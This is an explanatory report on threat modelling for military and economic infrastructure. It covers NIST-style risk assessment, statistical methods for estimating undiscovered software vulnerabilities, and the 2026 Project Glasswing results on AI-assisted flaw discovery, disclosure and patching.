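# Cyber risk from AI to military and economic infrastructure: threat modelling when the attack surface is unknown

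## Threat modelling and why the list of vulnerabilities stays incomplete

Threat modelling means working out in advance who might attack a system, how they might do it and how much damage would follow. Software engineers do it for single programs, and ministries for power grids or fleets. The resulting threat model describes the system and the ways it could fail under attack. It helps people decide where to spend a limited security budget.

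In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, fifteen practitioners reduce the work to four questions: what system a team is dealing with, what can go wrong, how the team will respond, and whether its work was good enough. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, writes that these questions organise most modern work in the field. The second question is the hardest to answer because nobody knows all the flaws in the software that an army or an economy runs on. AI has sped up the search for these flaws.

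### The standard procedure

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security guidance for federal agencies, and many private firms follow it too. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) sets out the usual procedure. Quinn, Ivy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management*, adapt it for managers who have to weigh cyber risk against every other kind. For a hospital, the work would go roughly like this:

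1. List the assets: the patient-record database, the pharmacy system, the terminals at the bedside.
2. List the vulnerabilities in each, such as a flaw in the database software.
3. List the threat actors, such as a criminal gang or a disgruntled employee.
4. For each plausible combination, judge how likely it is and how much harm it would do.
5. Rank the combinations.
6. Spend the budget from the top of the ranking down.

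Quinn and colleagues put threats before vulnerabilities, but NIST expects assessors to go back and forth between the steps.

Assessors judge likelihood by estimating how likely an attacker is to try, given the attacker's intent, capability and choice of targets, and then how likely an attempt is to cause harm. NIST prescribes no formula for combining the two estimates, but if both are probabilities, the natural step is to multiply them. For example, a one-in-five chance of an attempt this year and a one-in-two chance that the attempt causes harm give a one-in-ten chance of harm.

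The results go into a risk register, a table with one row for each scenario. In a sample entry from Quinn and colleagues, ransomware (software that locks files until the owner pays) encrypts 112,000 patient records, disrupts a hospital for 48 hours and costs it $1.14 million. If the hospital estimates a one-in-ten chance of this happening each year, its expected loss is $114,000 a year. Better backups that halved the damage would then be worth up to $57,000 a year, which the hospital can compare with their price.

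| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asset | Anything an organisation needs to do its work | A hospital's patient records |
| Vulnerability | A flaw in software, hardware or configuration that lets someone do what the system should forbid | A login page that accepts an empty password |
| Exploit | A working method of using a vulnerability | A script that submits the empty password and copies the records |
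| Zero-day | A vulnerability that the maker does not know of or has not yet fixed when an attacker can use it | The login flaw, before the software company hears of it |
| Backlog | Known vulnerabilities that nobody has yet repaired | A fix came out in March and the hospital has not installed it by June |
| Attack surface | All the points at which an attacker could try to enter or affect a system | The login page, staff email, the USB sockets on ward terminals |
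| Threat actor | A person, group or state able and willing to attack | A ransomware gang |
| Likelihood | The chance, over a stated period, that an attack happens and does harm | One in ten over the next year |
| Impact, or consequence | The size of the harm | Two days without patient records |
| Risk | Likelihood and impact taken together | An expected loss of $114,000 a year |
| Operational technology | Computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, cranes and generators | The controller that starts the hospital's emergency generator |
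| Cascade | A failure that spreads from one system or firm to others that depend on it | A power cut stops the water pumps, and the hospital loses its water |

Definitions of "vulnerability" and "threat" vary. NIST counts bad management and reliance on a fragile supplier as vulnerabilities, and floods and typing errors as threats. *Categorizing Threat* (Duggan, Thomas and colleagues, 2007), from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, reserves "threat" for a malevolent actor with a goal and some ability to pursue it. The difference matters for planning because such an actor, unlike a flood, looks for gaps in the defences.

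### What happens when the list has gaps

Assessors following Quinn and colleagues continue until they have checked every asset against the threats and vulnerabilities "currently understood". A risk that they fail to identify at this stage takes no part in the later analysis. In arithmetic terms, the planner's total is

expected yearly loss = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ

where p is the yearly chance of each scenario in the register and c is its cost. Leaving a scenario out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

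An incomplete list of vulnerabilities pushes spending towards known flaws and away from general protection, because some defences also work against unlisted flaws and the list gives them no credit for it. Suppose a hospital can afford one of two measures at the same price. Counting only the scenarios in its register, repairing a batch of known flaws would cut the expected loss by $60,000 a year, and dividing the network into sealed sections, so that an intruder in one cannot reach the others, would cut it by $45,000. The hospital therefore chooses the repairs. But a divided network also limits the damage from flaws that nobody has listed, and repairing known flaws generally does not. If that extra protection is worth more than $15,000 a year, the hospital chose wrongly and could not have found this out from its register.

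NIST's guidance acknowledges this gap and allows assessors to describe the general nature of a system's vulnerabilities without cataloguing every one. For the most capable attackers, whose behaviour is hardest to predict, it offers a range of assumptions about likelihood. At one end, the planner assumes that the attack is certain to come sooner or later, so only impact affects the ranking. At the other, the planner assumes that an attack nobody has observed is unlikely, which pushes the weight given to unknown flaws back towards zero.

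Even known vulnerabilities are difficult to assess one by one, because attackers often use several in sequence and some can be reached only after others have been exploited. A system with 100 known vulnerabilities has 970,200 possible ordered chains of three. Most would make no sense as attacks, but analysts still have to identify the ones that would. NIST therefore warns against pairing each threat with one vulnerability and prefers scenarios that follow an attack from start to finish.

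In *A Multidimensional Cyber Threat Scenario Enumeration Model for Resilience Engineering*, Dwivedi (2024) objects to threat lists built from past incidents, known vulnerabilities and intelligence reports, because each source covers only part of what could happen and attackers can combine actions in too many ways to consider individually. Dwivedi instead sorts scenarios by six broad features, including how the attacker gains access (through a network connection, the supply chain or physical contact) and whether the attack steals, corrupts or blocks information. Five features have three possible values and the sixth has five, so there are at most 3⁵ × 5 = 1,215 scenarios, however many flaws the software has. This leaves far fewer cases to consider, but the scheme misses any scenario its categories don't cover, and it doesn't show which scenarios an attacker could carry out today.

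### Three kinds of unknown

NIST lists several sources of uncertainty in risk assessments. Three need separate treatment because reducing one may not reduce the others.

Some vulnerabilities are already present in a product, but neither its maker nor its users have noticed them. Whether these flaws will ever run out has to be estimated. Even a complete list would soon be out of date, because new equipment and new uses of old equipment bring new flaws.

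*Quick-Start Guide for Using CSF 2.0* (Quinn, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a draft companion to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, separates risks unknown to some organisations from risks unknown to all. An organisation can deal with the first kind by learning what others already know, because documented remedies exist. The second kind has no documented remedies, so the draft recommends preparation that does not depend on the particular flaw: spare capacity, rehearsed recovery, and barriers that keep a failure in one component from reaching the next. It also advises organisations whose handling of known risks is still immature to put significantly more resources into those risks first. That advice seems right for a small firm with a long backlog of known risks, but it is less reassuring for an operator whose system a hostile state would spend years trying to enter.

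Some vulnerabilities stay off the list because they arise from dependencies between organisations that nobody has mapped. A hospital may know its own computers well and still not know that its pharmacy supplier and its ambulance dispatcher rent space in the same data centre. This exposure involves no undiscovered flaw, and the facts are usually available to anyone who asks the right people. But each organisation holds only some of the facts, and often nobody has the job of combining them. NIST warns that assessments of a single computer system tend to miss such exposure. Planners can usually treat the worst outcome for one system as an upper limit on the loss it could cause, but losses can exceed that limit when several risks occur together. Quinn and colleagues count complexity itself as a vulnerability, citing the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States, in which several moderate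 failures cascaded into a national emergency.

Assessors rate an attack as unlikely if it needs more skill or money than any known adversary has. If that skill becomes easy to acquire, the estimates for all such attacks become wrong at once, even though nothing in the defended system has changed. Duggan and colleagues point out that governments keep most detailed information about the more capable attackers secret, so the operators of power stations and pipelines cannot use it to design their defences. Dwivedi adds that forecasts of attackers' capabilities provide only limited foresight, which is a serious problem for military equipment meant to last for decades.

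Attackers also adapt to defences, which NIST calls threat shifting. An attacker who meets a barrier may wait, choose a weaker target, bring more resources or try another method. Repairing the listed flaws can therefore make the unlisted ones more attractive, and the probabilities in a risk register may change because the planner acted on them.

### Military and economic infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means systems such as power, water, transport, health and finance whose failure would seriously harm a country. Economic infrastructure is the part of it that production, trade and payments rely on, such as electricity grids, ports, railways, fuel pipelines, telephone networks and banks. Military infrastructure includes bases, weapons systems and command networks, and also whatever else armed forces rely on to move, supply themselves and communicate, whoever owns it.

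Defined that way, the two categories overlap heavily, because armed forces use civilian railways and power grids instead of building their own. CSC 2.0, which continues the work of a US congressional commission on cyber defence, has urged Congress to fund cybersecurity grants for civilian transport. It singles out strategic sealift ports, from which the armed forces ship heavy equipment, and airports that partner with the Department of Defense.

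Ports are a clear example of the overlap between military and economic infrastructure. According to a policy brief from NATO's cyber defence centre, described in Help Net Security's *Ports are getting smarter and more hackable*, ports handle 80 percent of global trade and are hubs of the alliance's logistics. Many remain under civilian control and have little connection to military cybersecurity planning. FreightWaves' *NATO warns ports vulnerable to ‘unprecedented’ cyber threats* reports that the brief also criticises NATO's 2011 maritime strategy for lacking a formal framework for working with commercial port operators.

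### A hypothetical port

Methods are easier to compare when applied to the same example, here a fictional medium-sized commercial port in an allied country. The port has four relevant parts.

| Part | What it does | Who runs it | Civilian users | Military users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cargo software | Records where each container stands and which ship, lorry or train takes it next | A private terminal company, with software from an outside supplier | Shipping lines, importers, customs officers | Army staff who book berths and track equipment |
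| Crane controls | Operational technology that moves containers and vehicles between ship and quay | The same terminal company; the crane maker provides maintenance | Shipping lines, exporters | Units loading vehicles and ammunition |
| Fuel depot | Stores fuel and pumps it to ships, lorries and a pipeline | A fuel company | Merchant ships, haulage firms, filling stations | Naval vessels, army convoys, an air base on the pipeline |
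| Rail link | Connects the quay to the national network, with its own signals and timetable system | The national railway | An inland car factory, grain exporters | An armoured brigade garrisoned inland |

A public port authority owns the land. The army owns none of the four parts and uses them under contract, rarely in peacetime and heavily in a crisis. The parts also depend on one another. Crane crews work from lists that the cargo software produces, trains leave when the software releases their containers, and the lorries in the yard fill up at the depot. All four parts get electricity and telephone service from outside companies.

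### Which unknown each method addresses

A risk assessment can start from vulnerabilities, from threats, or from assets and the harm that could come to them. NIST cautions that any single starting point may lead assessors to overlook some risks, and suggests adding a second. Much of the planning that deals with incomplete lists of vulnerabilities therefore starts from something the planner can know.

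Planners can deal with undiscovered flaws in several ways. Statistical estimates help a little, by suggesting how many flaws remain but not where they are. Catalogues of techniques describe what intruders do without reference to the particular vulnerability. Planners can also assume that zero-days exist and count how many an attack on the port's cranes would need. Or they can start from one of the worst outcomes, such as a month without loading ships, and look for measures that would prevent it whichever flaw the attacker used.

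Mapping dependencies can reveal some of the missing vulnerabilities. One body of work traces military missions to the civilian systems that support them, and another traces how a disruption spreads from firm to firm through an economy. Both are limited by how much infrastructure owners will share about their systems.

Planners use threat matrices for attackers whose abilities are changing. These tables sort threats into a few classes by stated attributes, so a newly formed group falls into an existing class even if the planner doesn't know its name.

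Grids of likelihood and impact, and estimates of financial loss, do not remove these unknowns. They combine the planner's beliefs about all three into a ranking or an amount of money, which carries over any errors in those beliefs. Under deep uncertainty, the parties cannot agree on probabilities or on a model that would supply them. Methods for choosing defences in these conditions look for measures that do tolerably well across many possible futures, rather than relying on a single set of probabilities.

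## Estimating how many vulnerabilities have not been found

Planners who cannot list a system's undiscovered vulnerabilities might at least estimate how many there are. If few remain, finding and fixing them can secure the system, but if many remain, the money may be better spent on backups and segmented networks. Researchers have disagreed for more than twenty years about which case is more common.

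In a 2014 conference speech, the security analyst Dan Geer considered whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. *Vulnerability Abundance* (Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, 2026) summarises the argument that each repair reduces exposure if vulnerabilities are sparse, but one more repair is "essentially irrelevant to security" if they are dense. According to *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023), Geer thought them scarce enough for a wealthy buyer to corner the world market. Spring also quotes Bruce Schneier, another security writer, who considers them plentiful but unevenly distributed, so that removing the easy ones still helps a lot.

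To estimate how many flaws it takes for the dense case to apply, suppose an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of finding any given flaw, independently of the others. If R flaws remain, the attacker's chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9ᴿ.

| Flaws remaining | Chance that the attacker finds at least one | The same chance after one more repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 27.1% | 19.0% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 61.3% |
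| 50 | 99.5% | 99.4% |

Fifty flaws are enough to count as "dense" against this attacker. Against a weaker one who finds only one flaw in a thousand, the same fifty give about a 5% chance of a break-in, and each repair removes roughly a fiftieth of that chance. So whether a repair matters depends on the attacker's skill as well as the number of flaws.

### Evidence from discovery rates

If a release has a limited stock of flaws and repairs use it up, reports of new flaws should become rarer as the release ages. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for this decline in a 2003 copy of ICAT, NIST's index of publicly known vulnerabilities. He chose four operating systems: Windows NT 4.0 (111 flaws), Solaris 2.5.1 (106), Red Hat Linux 7.0 (51) and FreeBSD 4.0 (39). He tried fitting a straight line and a decaying curve to the reports for each, and found no statistically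 significant decline in any.

Rescorla's decaying curve assumes that people find flaws in proportion to the number left:

reports per month = (N/θ) × e^(−t/θ)

Here N is the total number of flaws, t is the time since release in months, and θ sets how slowly the number of undiscovered flaws falls. Rescorla also fitted this curve to the ages at discovery of 1,391 flaws from many products, where reports did fall with age. The fit gave θ = 48.6 months and N = 1,521, only 130 more than had already been reported. But the sample exaggerated the decline, because products released late in the period had not been out long enough for flaws to be found at later ages. When he analysed flaws separately by the year they were introduced to reduce this bias, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. If the discovery rate is constant, the model puts no limit on the number of flaws, so the same records are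 consistent with either few flaws remaining or an unlimited number.

Even the favourable fit implies that flaws are found slowly. Rescorla gives the half-life of a flaw as about 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another, while his fitted θ implies 2.8. He recommended moving some effort from finding flaws to installing patches faster. Publishing a flaw also informs attackers, so in his model it is worthwhile only if attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway.

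OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long made security a priority, gave a different result. *Milk or Wine*, by Ozment and Schechter, followed it for 7.5 years and fifteen versions. Of 140 reported flaws, 87 were already in the first version studied. Those 87 were found at a rate of about 17 a year in the first three years and 8 a year in the remaining four and a half, and the paper reports strong statistical evidence of a decline. Still, half of these old flaws survived for at least 2.6 years. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) had predicted faster depletion from less data.

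OpenBSD may have been better maintained than the four products Rescorla studied, but neither study could measure how hard people were looking for flaws. Reports may fall because searchers lose interest, or hold steady while the number of remaining flaws shrinks because more people join the search. Ozment and Schechter also found 53 flaws that later versions had introduced, so a supplier can reduce the flaws in old code while new code adds others.

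### RAND's data on secret flaws

Public databases leave out the flaws that attackers keep to themselves, which matter most to a military planner. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a US research institute, got access to a private collection of zero-day exploits. The Intercept (2017) reported that the collection came from one anonymous supplier and covered 14 years.

On average, 6.9 years passed between a flaw's private discovery and its public disclosure. *The Life and Times of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Their Exploits*, Infowarrior's copy of RAND's summary, reports that a quarter of the flaws lasted less than about 1.5 years and a quarter lasted more than 9.5. No characteristic of a flaw predicted whether it would be long- or short-lived. According to the Intercept, severe flaws did not disappear sooner than minor ones.

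Outsiders rediscovered about 5.7% of the flaws in a year. Over the first ninety days, the figure was below 1%, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*. In a 2017 Black Hat presentation, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, Ablon warned that this percentage can change significantly with the length of the interval.

The rate of rediscovery would be low if many searchers were drawing from a large pool, or if they were searching different parts of a small one. Lawfare notes that the collection was small and perhaps unusual, and that Ablon and Bogart measured how often flaws became public. They could not see how often a foreign intelligence service found the same flaw and kept quiet. Brown, a practitioner at the exploit seller Exodus, put the average life nearer to one year, with a maximum of three, in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More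 Than One Group, Study Finds*.

This disagreement affects military budgets, since a weapon built on a flaw stops working when someone fixes the flaw. RAND estimated that maintaining at least five working weapons in JCW, a cyber weapon programme, would cost $125 million to $375 million over five years. It attributed the wide range to uncertainty about how long flaws last and how complex the weapons are.

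### Can a program have endless flaws?

Spring uses the theory of computation to argue that defenders should expect there will always be more flaws. A checker that could take any program with any input and mark each state the program passes through as secure or insecure would have to determine whether those states ever end, which amounts to determining whether the program ever stops. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can decide this for every program, so such a checker cannot exist.

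Turing's result does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited. Spring argues that a machine with unlimited memory is still the better model for a program connected to a network, since the program can go on receiving new input indefinitely. Spring adds that even an isolated program using 3.5 gigabytes of memory has about 10^8,400,000,000 possible states, far too many to check one by one.

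The proof rules out a universal checker but doesn't establish how many flaws exist, and most programs could still have only a few. Engineers also don't have to check every program state individually, because one logical statement can cover an enormous number of them. Spring cites Microsoft's use of mathematically verified code in a networking component of Windows, which eliminated many classes of flaw there. However, he argues that verified parts still have to exchange data with unverified ones, and that code can correctly implement a bad design.

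Some practical tools miss real flaws, while others report flaws that do not exist, sometimes so many that developers overlook the real ones. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) traces this trade-off to the same theoretical limits.

Spring points out that the number of vulnerabilities also depends partly on what the owner wants the system to forbid. A server that looks up internet addresses for anyone who asks is working correctly if its owner offers a public service, but has a vulnerability if the owner meant it only for staff.

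Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos set out to prove that one program can have infinitely many flaws. They wrote a 622-line program, the Vulnerability Factory, that contains 11 deliberate flaws. Each time it runs, it writes a new module with five more. The argument has four steps:

1. Every flaw is genuine. Each belongs to a type with hundreds of entries in CVE, the public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability its own number.
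2. Every flaw is distinct. Each module is a separate component with different settings, and a programmer can repair one without touching the others. The catalogue's rules would therefore give each flaw its own number.
3. The total has no upper limit. After k runs there are 11 + 5k flaws, so for any limit C it is enough to choose k greater than (C − 11)/5. To pass 1,000 flaws takes 198 runs, which give 1,001.
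4. The flaws can be put in a numbered list, by module and then by position within the module. This makes the set countably infinite, the same size of infinity as the whole numbers.

Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos count the same mistake in different modules as separate flaws, because the catalogue counts by component. Even if the catalogue rejected one of the five types, they argue, 4k flaws would remain. Their proof concerns an idealised machine with an unlimited counter. The counter in the actual program stops at about two billion, but they say the program could still produce some 10.7 billion flaws.

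A more serious difficulty for planners is that the program grows. Each run adds five flaws and a new module to hold them, so the number of flaws per module never rises. Real software, such as a port's cargo system, does not normally add a defective module each time it starts. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos acknowledge that their proof does not show that any individual piece of software has infinitely many flaws, and that it may still be possible to find and repair every flaw in a well-engineered program. Their wider theorem, that all software taken together has infinitely many flaws, is less surprising, since people could write an unlimited number of programs with one flaw in each.

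Few published vulnerabilities are known to have been exploited. One study found that attackers had exploited 2.6% of tracked vulnerabilities in 2019, and another put the cumulative share at about 6%. The US government's list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited had 1,484 entries at the end of 2025, under 0.75% of the more than 200,000 published. Some exploitation goes unnoticed, so these shares are probably too low. But attackers don't need many flaws. If four software products together ran on 90% of machines, one exploit for each product would be enough to threaten all of those machines.

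An infinite estimate of the number of flaws is therefore a poor guide to spending. A port with fifty flaws that its enemies can find could be in much more danger than one with ten thousand that nobody can find. Rescorla suggested a mixture of easy and hard-to-find flaws, in which searchers keep rediscovering a few obvious ones and hardly reduce the large number that remain.

### Capture-recapture

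Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back. Later they catch a second batch and count the marked fish. If a quarter of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about a quarter of all the fish in the lake.

The fictional port could try the same with its cargo software by hiring two teams to search it separately. Team A finds 40 flaws and team B finds 30, with 12 in common. Team A has therefore found 12 of team B's 30, or 40%. If it found 40% of all flaws as well, the total is 40 / 0.4, or 100:

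estimated total = (A's flaws × B's flaws) / flaws in common = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

The two teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, which leaves an estimated 42 undiscovered. Suppose the port repairs all 58. An attacker who searches as well as team B, and independently of both teams, would still find 30% of the remaining 42, or about 13, and could use them to get in.

The estimate is sensitive to the overlap. It would be 133 if the teams had happened to share 9 flaws, and 80 if they had shared 15. Matching errors can skew the estimate just as chance can. If an analyst fails to notice that two reports describe the same flaw, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too large.

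Correlation between the searchers causes a worse error. The formula assumes that team A's finding a flaw makes team B no more likely to find it. In practice, both teams tend to find the easy ones. Suppose the software really has 200 flaws, 40 easy and 160 hard:

| | Number | Team A finds | Team B finds | Found by both, on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy flaws | 40 | 24 (60%) | 18 (45%) | 10.8 |
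| Hard flaws | 160 | 16 (10%) | 12 (7.5%) | 1.2 |
| Total | 200 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

The port gets the same three numbers as before, 40, 30 and 12, and again estimates 100 flaws in total, which would leave 42 after the repairs. In fact 142 remain, and nearly all of them are hard to find. In this example the searchers are independent within each group, so the error comes entirely from the difference in difficulty. Shared training and tools would make the error larger. Two teams that relied on the same AI model, for instance, would probably overlook many of the same flaws.

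Dividing the work has the opposite effect. If team A examined only the login pages and team B examined mainly the links to the cranes, they might find just 4 flaws in common, and the formula would give 300.

Experts disagree about how strongly different searchers' discoveries are correlated. Rescorla's analysis assumed that searchers find flaws in random order. A correspondent on a mailing list objected that, in his experience, people tend to find the same bugs, and Rescorla (2004) agreed that the question was open and needed more study.

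Spring rejects the method for fuzzing, an automated technique that repeatedly runs a program on generated inputs, many of them malformed, and watches for crashes. His reasons are that it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw, and that the two sets of results are not statistically independent. Human teams can compare their reports more carefully, but they still share habits. A planner could reasonably treat 100 as a low estimate if the teams searched the whole system in similar ways, but should not rely on it if they divided the system between them.

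### Good-Turing estimates and residual risk

A second method needs only one searcher. It estimates the chance that the next test will show something new, and it does this by counting the behaviours that have appeared exactly once:

chance of something new = behaviours seen exactly once / number of tests

The Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that the next test will produce a result not seen before. Suppose the supplier of a port's cargo software sends it 1,000 generated messages and records how it responds to each. Most responses occur many times, but 12 occur only once. The estimate is 12 / 1,000, or 1.2%, so the next new response should take about 83 more messages.

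We can see why this works by treating each message in turn as if it had come last. Its response would have been new only if no other message had produced the same one. This is true of 12 of the 1,000 messages, so 1.2% is a sensible guess for the chance that message 1,001 will produce a new response.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this and related methods from ecology to software testing. It treats a test input as an animal that a biologist catches, and the program's behaviour as the animal's species. The number of species caught only once helps the biologist estimate how many have not yet been seen. Böhme ran a widely used fuzzer on six security-critical programs for a combined 8.2 months and found that the estimates became more accurate as testing went on.

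The useful quantity for security is residual risk, which here means the chance that the next test reveals a flaw when earlier tests have found none. A test that reveals a first flaw also shows a new behaviour, provided the tester's tools can recognise it, so the chance that the next test shows a new behaviour is an upper limit on residual risk. Before this work, a tester who had run a fuzzer for a week and found no flaws had no sound way to estimate the residual risk.

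A small chance that each input will do something new can still add up over billions of inputs. Böhme gives the example of a client who demands that this chance be at most one in 100 million. Google's fuzzing service at the time generated about 10 trillion inputs a day for more than 50 projects. A project that received a fiftieth of them, 200 billion, could meet the client's standard and still see up to 2,000 inputs a day that did something new, at least at first.

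### Correcting for dependent program elements

Fuzzers usually record which elements of a program's code each test reaches, and one test can reach thousands. These elements depend on one another, because a program can enter some only after passing through others. When a test enters a long, unexplored stretch of code, every element in that stretch counts as seen once, although only one unusual event occurred.

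*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary program. Its correction, which adapts a method by the statisticians Ma and Chao, counts the tests that reached at least one element that no other test reached, rather than counting the elements themselves.

| Tests run | Elements seen in exactly one test | Good-Turing estimate | Tests containing such an element | Corrected estimate |
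| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99 | 4 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1,021 | 10.21 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 190 | 1,533 | 8.07 | 3 | 0.02 |

In this setting, the original formula estimates the expected number of new elements in the next test, which can be well above one. Its value of 10.21 therefore can't be read as a probability. The corrected figure estimates the chance that the next test reaches at least one new element.

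Lee and Böhme tried both versions on eight real programs, including FreeType, which draws fonts. After 24 hours of testing FreeType, 425 elements had appeared in exactly one test each, but they came from only 59 tests. When the researchers ran the same number of tests again, 58 of the new tests reached new code. Across the eight programs, the corrected method's median error was about one-fifth of the original's.

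Errors of this size waste testing time. For the database program SQLite, the true chance of reaching new code fell to one in 1,000 after about 6 minutes. A tester who planned to stop at that threshold would have stopped after 7 minutes using the corrected estimate, but after almost 6 hours using the original.

The corrected estimate is still too high because new code does not always contain a new flaw. In four programs with real bugs, it was roughly 40 to 350 times higher than the actual chance of finding a new flaw, while the original estimate was about 125 to 3,600 times too high. Overestimating this chance wastes testing time but does not give false reassurance.

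Estimates can be falsely reassuring when the fuzzer adapts during the search. Many modern fuzzers keep inputs that reached new code and build later tests from them, so the odds change as the search proceeds. Here, one existing estimator was on average more than 2,000 times too low. Lee and Böhme's version was on average about 30 times too high, which is safer but still not precise.

### Why the estimate depends on the searcher

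Böhme limits his claim to undiscovered behaviours "within the fuzzer's search space". Suppose the supplier's fuzzer sends the cargo software a million messages about containers, and only two responses occur exactly once. The estimated chance that the next message produces a response not seen before is then two in a million. That may be a good estimate for this fuzzer, but it doesn't cover flaws the fuzzer can't reach. If a mistake in the access rules lets a haulage firm change customs records after logging in, a fuzzer that never logs in cannot find it, though someone who reads the access rules might notice it in an afternoon.

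Capture-recapture has the same limitation. If neither of the port's teams could recognise a certain type of flaw, the software could contain a thousand such flaws without changing any of the three numbers in the formula.

A stronger AI model may read code that a fuzzer only runs, or combine steps that human teams would not think to try together. Earlier tests sampled from a different set of possibilities, so they are weak evidence of what the model will find. Attackers also concentrate on the parts of a system they expect to be weak, so their chance of finding a vulnerability can be far higher than a correct estimate for a tester who picks inputs at random.

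The figures still help in managing a search. If the supplier's fuzzer has nearly stopped finding new behaviour, the next month's budget is probably better spent on a different method than on more fuzzing. If the new method then finds twenty flaws in a week, the port learns that the earlier estimate was low because of the fuzzer's limits. The port should record which method produced each estimate, and make a new estimate when a more capable method becomes available to it or its enemies.

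## What AI has changed in discovery, repair and attack

In April 2026 Anthropic, an AI company, gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that finds software flaws and writes exploits for them with little human help. Anthropic limited the programme, Project Glasswing, to defensive work. Partners such as Microsoft, Cisco and JPMorganChase could use the model to search their own code and open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse. Much of the world's important software could therefore be searched at once with a more capable tool than before.

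*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes such a search. A user gives the model a short instruction and access to a program. The model reads the code, guesses where it might fail, tests each guess and returns a report with a working exploit. This used to take a skilled researcher weeks.

### Project Glasswing's discoveries

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as in Firefox 148, which it had searched with an older Anthropic model. Browser versions two releases apart share most of their code, so most of the extra flaws were probably already in Firefox 148 and the older model failed to find them.

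Outsiders cannot check the partners' totals, because companies rarely publish a flaw before they have fixed it. More is public about open-source software. By 22 May, Anthropic had run the model on over 1,000 projects and had 23,019 candidate flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 high or critical. Researchers, mostly from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and agreed with the high or critical rating for 1,094 (62.4%). Anthropic used the 62.4% rate to project that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 were real flaws of high or critical severity. The projection assumes that the 1,752 were typical, and it leaves out the 16,817 candidates that the model rated medium or low.

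Anthropic had by then reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, the people (often volunteers) who look after an open-source project, and 75 had been patched. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) relayed the company's public tally for flaws of every severity, which was 1,596 reported and 97 patched. Anthropic pointed out that most reports were still within the 90 days that finders usually allow for a fix, and that it was probably missing patches released without an announcement. It also conceded that maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked it to slow down.

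In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found the small number of patches odd, called the data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic was asking readers to trust it without releasing details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Published tests suggest it did have a lead, though they mostly measure exploiting flaws rather than finding them. In one test cited by Mosk, Mythos wrote working exploits for 157 of 898 real vulnerabilities and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 120. Sceptics quoted in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) say the two models were level on a range of other benchmarks.

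By November, Anthropic (2026) had published newer figures on its dashboard that also include discoveries by the company's other models.

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 (rated high or critical) | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
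| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The patched share doubled in five months, which supports Anthropic's point that patches take time. But maintainers patched 532 flaws in that period while the models added 14,947 candidate flaws, about 28 for every patch.

The security company VulnCheck gives a harsher count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Only 217 entries in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings, were marked as fixed, 15 of them since September. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) compares VulnCheck's reading with the dashboard and accepts only part of the criticism, noting that Anthropic's public record omits fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make in their own products.

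Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the 94.2% includes duplicates and real flaws that the maintainer does not intend to fix. The figure covers only findings that an outside firm reviewed, and 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without that review. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, with nine still undecided. Sorting such reports is a large part of the work for a small team.

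### What changed at the firms with access

Finding many vulnerabilities doesn't show that anybody is safer. Mosk looked for evidence in the public record of vulnerabilities, comparing 13 large Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. None of the Chinese firms could join Glasswing because Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025.

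The method compares growth rates. If, for example, the Glasswing firms' monthly disclosures tripled while those of the Chinese firms rose by half, Mosk would attribute a doubling to model access (3 / 1.5 = 2). This is right only if both groups' disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same rate. As a check, Mosk repeated the comparison as if the programme had started a year earlier, and found no effect.

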